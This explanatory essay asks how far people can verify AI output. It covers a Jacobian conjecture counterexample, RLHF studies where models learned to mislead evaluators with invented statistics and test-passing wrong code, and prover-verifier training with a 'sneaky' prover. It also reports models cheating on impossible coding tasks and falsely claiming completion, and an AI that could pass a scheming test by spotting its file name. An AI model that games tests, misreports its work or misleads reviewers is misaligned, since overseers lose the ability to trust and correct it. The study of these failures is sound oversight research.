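A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from July 2026 is a better test of the premise, because specialists had failed for decades to find one. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map is reversible near any point where its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's derivatives, is not zero. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

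SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample in three dimensions using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Half of the check is arithmetic with fractions. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero, and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, Q = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse, because an inverse would have to return both.

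The other half of the check is to show that the determinant is always −2. This takes some calculus and enough algebra that a computer algebra program helps. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification". Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with software that checks each logical step. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, revised in November, reports that the conjecture is false in every dimension above two and still open in dimension two.

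A reviewer who relied on plausibility might well have rejected the claim. Alpöge announced it in a casual social media post, quoted in the headline of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* reports that at least five earlier published proofs of the conjecture turned out to be wrong. The formula also looks like an unlikely coincidence. Tao estimates that making the determinant constant ought to require satisfying 1,299 equations, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

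Cook (2026) describes a false alarm of this kind in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before somebody found the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open, which matched almost everything written about the conjecture up to that week. Cook's question didn't include the formula, so Claude could rely only on its prior knowledge.

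Checking a claim that a conjecture is true can be a very different job, as a claimed proof from 2004 shows. Agol (2004), in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, forwarded an email in which the mathematician Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional case of the conjecture. Hochster had spent about 100 hours checking every detail and wrote, "It is correct." According to a note on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, he later confirmed that the proof had a flaw and was retracted soon after the announcement. The note is an editor's account of a private email, which is weak evidence, but the two-dimensional case is still open, so the proof evidently failed.

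Although Hochster was an expert, he took far longer to check a proof than anyone needs to check the counterexample. Checking a proof is harder because it has to cover every possible map and one bad step can ruin it, whereas a reviewer checking a counterexample has to confirm only two facts about a single map.

The reviewer also doesn't need to know how the map was found. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) writes that it was not at all clear to him how Alpöge had found it, although he had worked on the problem since 1985. He then built essentially the same map by hand, making the simplest choice he could at each step. But the reviewer does need to know what the conjecture states. Someone who can do the fractions but has never heard of a Jacobian determinant can confirm that the map sends two points to the same place, but has to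 trust someone else about why that matters.

### Wentworth's objection

Examples like these have made "verification is easier than generation" a popular slogan in discussions of how people might supervise AI. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks it is a bad guide to delegating work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) contrasts his view with the one he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

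Wentworth believes that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find a needless flaw that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a person's neck may hurt for months before they work out that their desk and screen hold it at a bad angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects that people who delegate research to AI systems will likewise not know what to look for, and that the work will be bad in ways they don't see.

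He also describes tasks where it is unclear what a check would involve. To verify that a fridge is the best one for him, he would need an exact account of his own long-term values, which he doesn't have. If a contractor sends him a large amount of code, he could in principle prove that it does what he wants, but writing down exactly what he wants may take as much work as writing the code. If a product with 100 separately made parts fails, the worker who made one of them may never find out whether that part caused the failure.

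One commenter on the post pointed out that the slogan makes a comparison. Fridges may well have faults that buyers can't see, but this counts against the slogan only if buyers would find it easier to build a better fridge than to find the faults. Another wrote that he could tell that his water bottle was watertight and that his pepper grinder ground pepper, though he couldn't make either. Others thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who in their view doesn't believe verification is generally easy.

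Checking work can be easier than producing it, but that helps a reviewer who lacks expertise less than it helps a buyer. If skill were a number, and a task took 90 to do and 60 to check, a reviewer with a skill of 40 still couldn't check it. Every task in an office could be easier to check than to do and still be too hard for anyone there to check.

A more practical reply is that a reviewer can refuse whatever they don't understand. Nobody can write a program that decides, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any they can't follow and ask for a simpler one. They will reject some programs that would have stopped, and the method doesn't help when a program only looks simple. A commenter on Wentworth's post likewise distinguished outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs the reviewer wrongly feels sure about,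 and called the second kind the risky one. He thought these were rare with a good reviewer, but gave no figures.

Another answer is to have someone else look for the faults. A specialist may need weeks to find a security hole, but can often demonstrate it by breaking in, and the owner can see that the attack worked without following the reasoning behind it. Debate between AI systems relies on a similar idea. However, a failed attack doesn't prove that there are no holes, which is what the owner wants to know.

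One critic objected that Wentworth had slid from claiming that some properties are hard to verify to claiming that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that some can be enough, because if people's safety depends on an AI system having a property that nobody can verify, verifying everything else does not make the system safe to rely on. This argument is good when a single missed error would be disastrous, but much weaker for a sales report, where catching most of the errors is very useful even if a few get through.

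### Which tasks have cheap checks

Easy checks are most common where the answer is a definite object and somebody can state exactly what conditions it must meet. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check against the rules. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 mathematical problems of this sort, most of them unsolved, to test AI systems. Some require an object better than the best one known, and others require the first known object with certain properties. A program can fully check either kind of answer.

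In the largest group of problems, the task is to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. The program accepts a formula that matches the known value to up to 20 digits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is strong evidence but not proof, since a wrong formula could match those digits and differ in later ones. An easy check may therefore fall just short of verification even in mathematics.

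| Claim | Cheap check | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| This matrix is the product of A and B | Freivalds' test | How to multiply a matrix by a vector |
| This number is not prime | Multiply the supplied factors | Arithmetic |
| This conjecture is false | Work through the supplied counterexample | What the conjecture states |
| This program has a security hole | Watch a working attack | What a break-in looks like |
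| This theorem is true | None, unless a computer can check the proof | The field, for each step of the proof |
| This program has no security holes | None in general | Every way in which an attacker might get in |
| This medical finding is correct | None from the paper alone | The field, and often the result of a repeat study |
| This is the best fridge for me | None | What I will care about in ten years |

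The sceptic's first premise is false for the top four rows and close to true for the rest. Even in the lower rows, a reviewer can sometimes show that a claim is wrong. A single break-in refutes the claim that a program has no security holes, and a medical paper that reports more recoveries than patients can't be right.

Many real tasks belong in more than one row. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. That is true of the parts users see, such as whether a photo has loaded, but they can't see whether the site stores their passwords securely.

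## Why the errors that remain are the ones that look right

AI developers fix the errors that people notice, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that look right. Similarly, website users complain when a photo fails to load, so engineers fix it, but insecurely stored passwords can go unnoticed for years.

People draw three conclusions from this, and often run them together:

1. Wrong outputs look more convincing as systems improve.
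2. Appearance predicts correctness less well.
3. Accepted outputs are more often wrong.

These claims concern different quantities in the earlier formula. More convincing wrong outputs lower *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. How well appearance predicts correctness depends on how far *d* is above *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The error rate of accepted work depends on *d*, *f* and *w*, the share of all outputs that are wrong. Because *w* normally falls as systems improve, the error rate of accepted work can fall even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors.

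### Two invented systems

Suppose the same reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from each of two systems. All the figures are invented.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong (*w*) | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs that the reviewer flags (*d*) | 70% | 20% |
| Correct outputs that the reviewer flags (*f*) | 10% | 10% |
| Accepted outputs that are wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Flags that are right | 82% | 18% |

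The weaker system produces 400 wrong outputs. The reviewer flags 280 of them, along with 60 correct outputs, and accepts the other 120 wrong outputs and 540 correct ones. Review therefore cuts the error rate from 40% to about 18%. The stronger system produces 100 wrong outputs. The reviewer flags 20 of them, along with 90 correct outputs, and accepts the other 80 wrong outputs and 810 correct ones. Here review cuts the error rate only from 10% to about 9%.

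The stronger system is safer without review than the weaker system is with it, but reviewing the stronger system's output achieves almost nothing.

For accepted work to get worse, reviewing has to deteriorate faster than the system improves. This is easier to see with odds. The odds that an accepted output is wrong are

[w / (1 − w)] × [(1 − d) / (1 − f)]

The first factor is the odds before review, and the second is the effect of review. From the weaker system to the stronger one, the first falls to a sixth of its value, while the second rises from about 0.33 to 0.89, which means that review lowers the odds less. The improvement in the system easily outweighs the decline in review.

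As long as *d* is larger than *f*, the share of accepted work that is wrong can rise above the weaker system's 18% only if more than 18% of the new system's outputs are wrong. Suppose the new system's error rate is 25%, and the reviewer again flags 20% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. About 23% of the accepted outputs are then wrong. A customer who switched from the weaker system would end up with worse accepted work, even though the new system is better. This is most likely to happen when people give a better system harder tasks, because its error rate then falls less than they expect.

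Appearance can also remain just as good a guide to correctness when wrong outputs become more convincing, if correct outputs become more convincing too. Suppose a system's writing style changes while the share of its outputs that are wrong stays at 20%. Before the change, a reviewer flagged 70% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the correct ones. The reviewer now flags 65% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. Wrong outputs have become slightly more convincing, but the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong has fallen from about 9.7% to 8.4%.

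### Visible errors go first

One reason *d* falls is that people remove visible errors first. Suppose 300 of the weaker system's 400 errors are obvious and 100 are subtle, and the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewer then catches 270 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, or 70% of the total. Subtle errors make up a quarter of the errors before the review and three quarters of the 120 that remain after it.

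Developers filter out errors in a similar way. They hear about the errors that users notice, and they write tests for the kinds of failure they know about. Suppose they turn the weaker system into the stronger one by removing nearly all the obvious errors, so that 12 obvious errors and 88 subtle ones remain. The same reviewer, still catching 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, now finds about 20 of the 100.

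The reviewer's overall detection rate has fallen from 70% to 20%, although the reviewer is just as good as before, no individual error is better disguised, and there are slightly fewer subtle errors. A falling detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a system has learned to persuade reviewers.

Users can make the filter worse by asking again whenever an answer looks wrong. This is sensible if the system sometimes gets the question right, but if it always gets the question wrong, the user will reject wrong answers until one looks right.

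### Training on approval

Filtering selects among errors that a system already makes, while training can change the errors themselves or how the system presents them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs or choose between pairs of them. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will approve of. They then train the language model, over many rounds, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

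When a language model is trained on people's approval, they sometimes approve wrong answers, for example because the answers sound confident or cite statistics. The training then rewards confidence and statistics as well as correctness, even if nobody intends it to. On questions the model can't answer correctly, it may only be able to score better by making its answers look right.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a related effect that Sharma and colleagues found in ratings collected by Anthropic. The raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

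### Whether approval training misleads reviewers

Flattery is fairly easy to spot, and it doesn't show that reviewers miss more errors after RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by comparing people's judgements of the same models before and after the training. They call it the first systematic study of models that learn to mislead people without anyone intending it.

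One task was to answer questions about long passages, mostly stories, from the QuALITY dataset. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task was to write Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. Both tasks have known answers. Several people without a time limit had agreed on the right choice for the questions. The programming problems came with an average of 34 unit tests each, and each test runs the program on some input and checks the result.

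Wen and colleagues trained small models, with about seven billion parameters. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

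In the main study, 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

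RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. But the evaluators approved more of their outputs and made more mistakes:

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

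The last column gives the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The rise therefore can't be due to a change in which problems it got wrong. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than coin flips.

The error rate rose after RLHF for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people do not explain the results. Lower effort does not explain them either, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after it.

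The models' errors were harder to see after RLHF. Before it, a model might argue for one answer and end up defending the other, or support its choice with irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator cited a model's made-up economic statistics as a reason for agreeing with its answer.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem often failed the evaluator's first test, even though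 it passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. They had people judge outputs for 160 of the original 250 problems in each task. The models became more accurate, and misses rose much less than they had after training on the flawed rewards. The arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing, because training had not rewarded the model for improving them, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. So people had been misled largely because wrong outputs could earn the flawed rewards.

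These evaluators lacked time rather than skill. Given an hour, most could probably have found the right answer to a reading question. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled evaluators would do better.

### A challenge to the experiment

A more serious problem is the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had received only the first few hundred tokens of each story during RLHF. When they asked GPT-4o whether these fragments were enough to answer the questions, it judged that they were not for 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to find the right answer, and because the reward models couldn't identify it either, sounding plausible was almost the only way to earn a reward.

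The first rerun of the training with the general reward model reproduced the original pattern, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. Each trained model picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the next rerun, both models received the full story, and Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2 as the language model and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

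They also tested the newer model and the new instructions on the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on other details of the set-up as well as the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues' challenge is also incomplete. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how often the corrected model's wrong answers would have fooled people, and they did not retrain the models in the other two experiments. The programming experiment cut problem descriptions short about a third of the time. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in an earlier version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

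That version includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to simulate people who have no time to check a long article. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model can't detect even crude fabrications without the passage, while a hurried person can still look up one quotation, and the evaluators in the study had the passage.

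The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where raters and models usually have the relevant text, but better evidence about what happens when the judge can't tell right from wrong. People who read the trained models' arguments judged less accurately than people who read the untrained models' arguments. A reviewer who can't follow a proof or program may be in much the same position as the reward model. They have all of it in front of them, but their approval depends mostly on how it looks.

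Both the corrected training and the training on true correctness suggest that the remedy is to make the reward depend on whether the work is right, though this is harder when nobody available can tell whether it is.

### Errors in automated research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute discuss plans to have AI systems do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. The researchers supervising this work would have to use it to decide whether the next system was safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the work could convince these researchers and still be wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

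Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is using a laboratory test of honesty to judge how a system will behave after release. People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why people might miss more of the AI systems' mistakes.

One reason is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval pushes a system towards work that its judges like. This removes errors that the judges reliably catch, so the errors that survive are concentrated among those they miss. Human researchers also want approval, but nobody has adjusted them over many rounds to get it.

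AI systems may also make errors unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a test to catch a system scheming against its users, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The system under test might see the name and behave well. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

Errors unlike human ones can be easier or harder to notice, though. Some look bizarre, and people notice them at once. Others are in places where reviewers have learned not to look, because human authors rarely go wrong there. The file name is easy to see but also easy to overlook. Experiments are needed to find out whether such errors raise or lower *d*, and Bowkis and colleagues do not offer any.

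Their third concern is that the systems' errors may be correlated. Copies of one model share their training, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and their conclusion is wrong whenever that assumption is false, the chance is at least 5%. A reviewer who checks each paper separately and finds nothing wrong could still be far too confident in the conclusion. Goldman raised the same difficulty with his example of an expert with a thousand followers, but here perhaps nobody knows what the papers have in common.

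Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions, but they expect AI systems to share more of them and to produce far more papers. Reviewers would then have less time for each paper and more possible connections to consider. Some arguments may also use concepts that no human reviewer understands.

In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that researchers could rely on later work to expose mistakes in AI safety, since the first clear sign of a mistake might be that a dangerous system was already in use.

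This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite current errors by two models from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People caught these serious faults, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. They base their claim that the remaining errors will be harder to see mainly on how training works.

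### Training for work that is easy to check

An optimist can reply that better systems make fewer errors and may explain their work better. Developers can train a model on tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks with thorough tests, and hope that it also becomes more reliable elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues answer that nobody can measure this improvement on tasks where nobody can recognise good work. That is a good reason to doubt the improvement on those tasks, but it doesn't show that the improvement doesn't happen.

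A better answer to the worry about appearance would be to train systems to produce work that people can check, not just work that reads well. If a wrong calculation is laid out in small, clear steps, at least one step has to be wrong, and a reviewer who can judge each step has a good chance of finding it.

Training a model to be correct doesn't by itself make its work clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People paid to judge the solutions within 45 seconds got slower and less accurate as the training went on, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

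Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller one called the verifier:

1. The verifier learns from examples to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
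3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the process starts again.

Unlike ordinary training on approval, this method includes a sneaky prover. If a confident tone raises the verifier's score, the sneaky prover will use one too, and the next verifier will learn that the tone is not evidence of correctness. Over several rounds, the helpful prover has to rely more on features that are hard to reproduce in a wrong solution.

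The verifiers became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. The human judges also got faster and more accurate at checking the prover's solutions. By the end of training, they could judge its solutions about as well as the ones it wrote before training, although it now solved many more problems. This is direct evidence that a system can improve without its work becoming harder to check.

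Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, whereas later ones were mostly sound with one local flaw, such as a misread sentence in the problem. People caught fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues admit was flawed. A developer would not release the sneaky version of the model, but its behavior shows that a model can learn to make subtle errors when its training rewards them.

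Training for clearer solutions reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, against 80% for the one trained only to be correct. A developer who competes on accuracy has an obvious reason not to train for checkability.

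Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a "solver" only to get the right answer, and a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the answer. On a test of school mathematics, the solver's own solutions were right 57.0% of the time and the translated ones 56.9%. Their version of the older method reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that it may have done worse partly because the model did not reason before writing its proof.

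The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. A translator also has to preserve the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so it could make wrong answers look better too. A perfectly trained verifier would in theory reject every wrong answer however the translator presented it, but users would still need to know how many wrong answers got past people in practice.

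It is also unclear how far legibility training can help an outclassed reviewer. The judges in Kirchner and colleagues' study were checking school mathematics, so they lacked time rather than expertise. The method worked when the verifier was trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. Both methods also use problems with known answers, and much of the work people most want to check has no known answers.

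### Separating capability from training

If greater capability by itself makes errors look right, reviewers will keep getting worse at catching them as systems improve, but developers can address the problem by changing the reward used in training if that reward is the main cause.

Despite its faults, Wen and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of the reward from the effect of greater accuracy better than most. RLHF left the models about as accurate as before, so greater skill at the task can't explain why people missed more of their errors. Training on true correctness made the models more accurate, and misses rose much less. So on these tasks, the choice of reward mattered more than the gain in accuracy.

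Kirchner and colleagues' results only partly fit this. They rewarded one model only for correctness, and people still got worse at judging its work. But its solutions had become unintelligible rather than persuasive, and a confused reviewer may reject correct work as well as accept wrong work. The judges' overall accuracy doesn't show which happened more often.

Neither study compared larger and smaller models given the same training. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model at each of several sizes, one for human approval and the other for correctness. The same reviewers would then judge outputs from all the models without knowing which model produced each one. If *d* fell as the models grew under both kinds of training, capability itself would be making errors harder to see. If it fell only in the models trained for approval, the reward would be the more likely cause.

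The experimenters would also have to account for larger models getting different questions wrong. Those models' errors are mostly on hard questions, where reviewers might do badly whoever wrote the answer. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them got wrong would keep the difficulty the same, much as Wen and colleagues did when they calculated misses. If *d* fell with size across all wrong answers but stayed level on the shared questions, the fall would be due to larger models making fewer errors on easy questions, not to their errors being better disguised.

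## Code that runs and is wrong

People who can't read code can still run it and see whether the program starts, the screen looks right and the answers seem sensible. If it comes with automated tests, they can also see whether it passes them. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that this works well for programs with a visual interface, because users can see how they behave.

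The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this way of working "vibe coding" in February 2025. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) define it in *Vibe Coding* as telling an AI system in ordinary language what the program should do, then checking the result by running the code instead of reading it.

Scientists who use AI coding assistants mostly check the code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected their accounts of how they had checked it. Running the code came up in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Some respondents may have run tests without mentioning them. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the checks they reported. It depended more on how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task alone.

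### What running a program doesn't show

A few trial runs will usually miss an error that affects only rare inputs. Suppose a program fails on one input in 1,000. A reviewer who tries 20 inputs at random has a 98% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If 10,000 customers each use the program once a day, about ten of them will encounter the error every day.

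Other errors appear only when several people use a program at once. For example, a clinic's booking program might check whether an appointment is free and then record the patient's name. If two patients request the last appointment at nearly the same moment, the program may find it free for both before recording either name. Both patients then receive a confirmation, but a reviewer who tests the program alone will never see this happen.

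Security is even harder to judge from the screen, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that make the code fail. In March 2025, a founder with no technical background advertised that AI had written all the code for his paid online service, Enrichlead. Michels and colleagues report that within 48 hours outsiders were exploiting exposed access keys and bypassing its paywall, and he soon shut the service down. In February 2026, a security firm found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no rules limiting who could read which database records, which exposed 1.5 million access tokens. A customer using either service normally would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

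*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, were among the most common. It also describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who said they could easily identify most kinds of bug. But they found it hard to diagnose misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten special cases, which don't necessarily stop a program from running.

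### An insurance refund

Suppose an insurer asks an AI system for a program that refunds the unused part of a premium when a customer cancels. The system uses this formula:

refund = premium × unused days ÷ 365

A customer pays an insurer 1,200 for the calendar year 2028 and cancels with 90 days left. The program calculates the refund as 1,200 × 90 ÷ 365 = 295.89. But the contract requires dividing by the actual number of days in the year, and 2028 is a leap year, so the correct refund is 1,200 × 90 ÷ 366 = 295.08. The program pays out 0.81 too much. Over 100,000 such refunds, the insurer would lose about 81,000.

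A plausibility check is very unlikely to catch this. Ninety days is about a quarter of a year, and a quarter of 1,200 is 300, so 295.89 looks fine. The program is right in an ordinary year, so someone who tests it with policies for 2026 and 2027 will find nothing wrong.

Reading the code doesn't show whether the formula is correct either, because some contracts do fix the divisor at 365. The reviewer has to know what this contract requires.

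One input would expose the error to almost anyone. If the customer cancels before the policy starts, all 366 days are unused and the program refunds 1,203.29, more than the customer paid. But a reviewer who thinks to test a full leap year has probably already thought of the problem.

### Rules that a reviewer has to know

The refund bug comes from experiments that Zietsman, an independent researcher, published in March 2026. The reviewers were AI models, not people. Each of the three sets contained five Python functions, each with one planted bug. A model reviewed each function five times without a specification of what the function should do.

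The bugs in the first set were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years. Anthropic's Claude, the only reviewer, caught all five in every run.

In the second set, each bug broke a convention of the field the code served. Claude caught the 365-day divisor in all five runs. Zietsman attributes this to programmers treating a fixed 365 as a common warning sign. A reviewer can therefore suspect the formula without knowing the insurance rule, but only the contract can confirm the suspicion. In every run, Claude also caught a tax calculation that ignored tax brackets and an aircraft maintenance rule that required two limits to be reached when either should have been enough. It caught an error about shares in a start-up company in four of the five runs.

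Claude never caught the fifth bug. The function estimated interest rates between known points along a straight line, but bond markets conventionally use a log-linear method. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data were in order and then declared the implementation correct. That objection looked careful, so it would have reassured someone who relied on these reviews.

For the third set, Zietsman used four reviewers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also ran on a Claude model. The table shows how many of five runs caught each bug.

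| Subject of the rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digits in ships' identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Order of diagnosis codes in medical records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel function gave jets 45 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 30, which reverses the rule. The wrong version looks reasonable because a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve. Claude stated in every run that the swapped figures were the official ones. Under the medical rule, a code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the principal diagnosis. All 20 reviews missed the violation.

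Small hints in the code greatly affected the results. In the first version of the second set, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to rewrite those comments. Amazon Q at first caught the gas-day bug in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer.

The study used fifteen bugs chosen to test a theory, so it can't show how often AI reviewers miss errors in ordinary work. The reviewers also saw only faulty functions, so the study didn't measure how often they flag correct code. Newer models may well know more of these rules. But as Zietsman argues, a model can't have learned an internal company policy that was never published, so a reviewer checking code against such a policy needs to see it.

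### What developers overlook

Human reviewers miss errors that take much less specialised knowledge to find. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and nobody found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some caught more errors partly because they flagged more issues overall.

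Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, compared a famous vulnerability with an obscure one. They asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review code for managing employees' holidays. In one version, the program inserted a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type commands of their own. Programmers learn about this vulnerability, called SQL injection, from textbooks. In the other, the program accepted an amount without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

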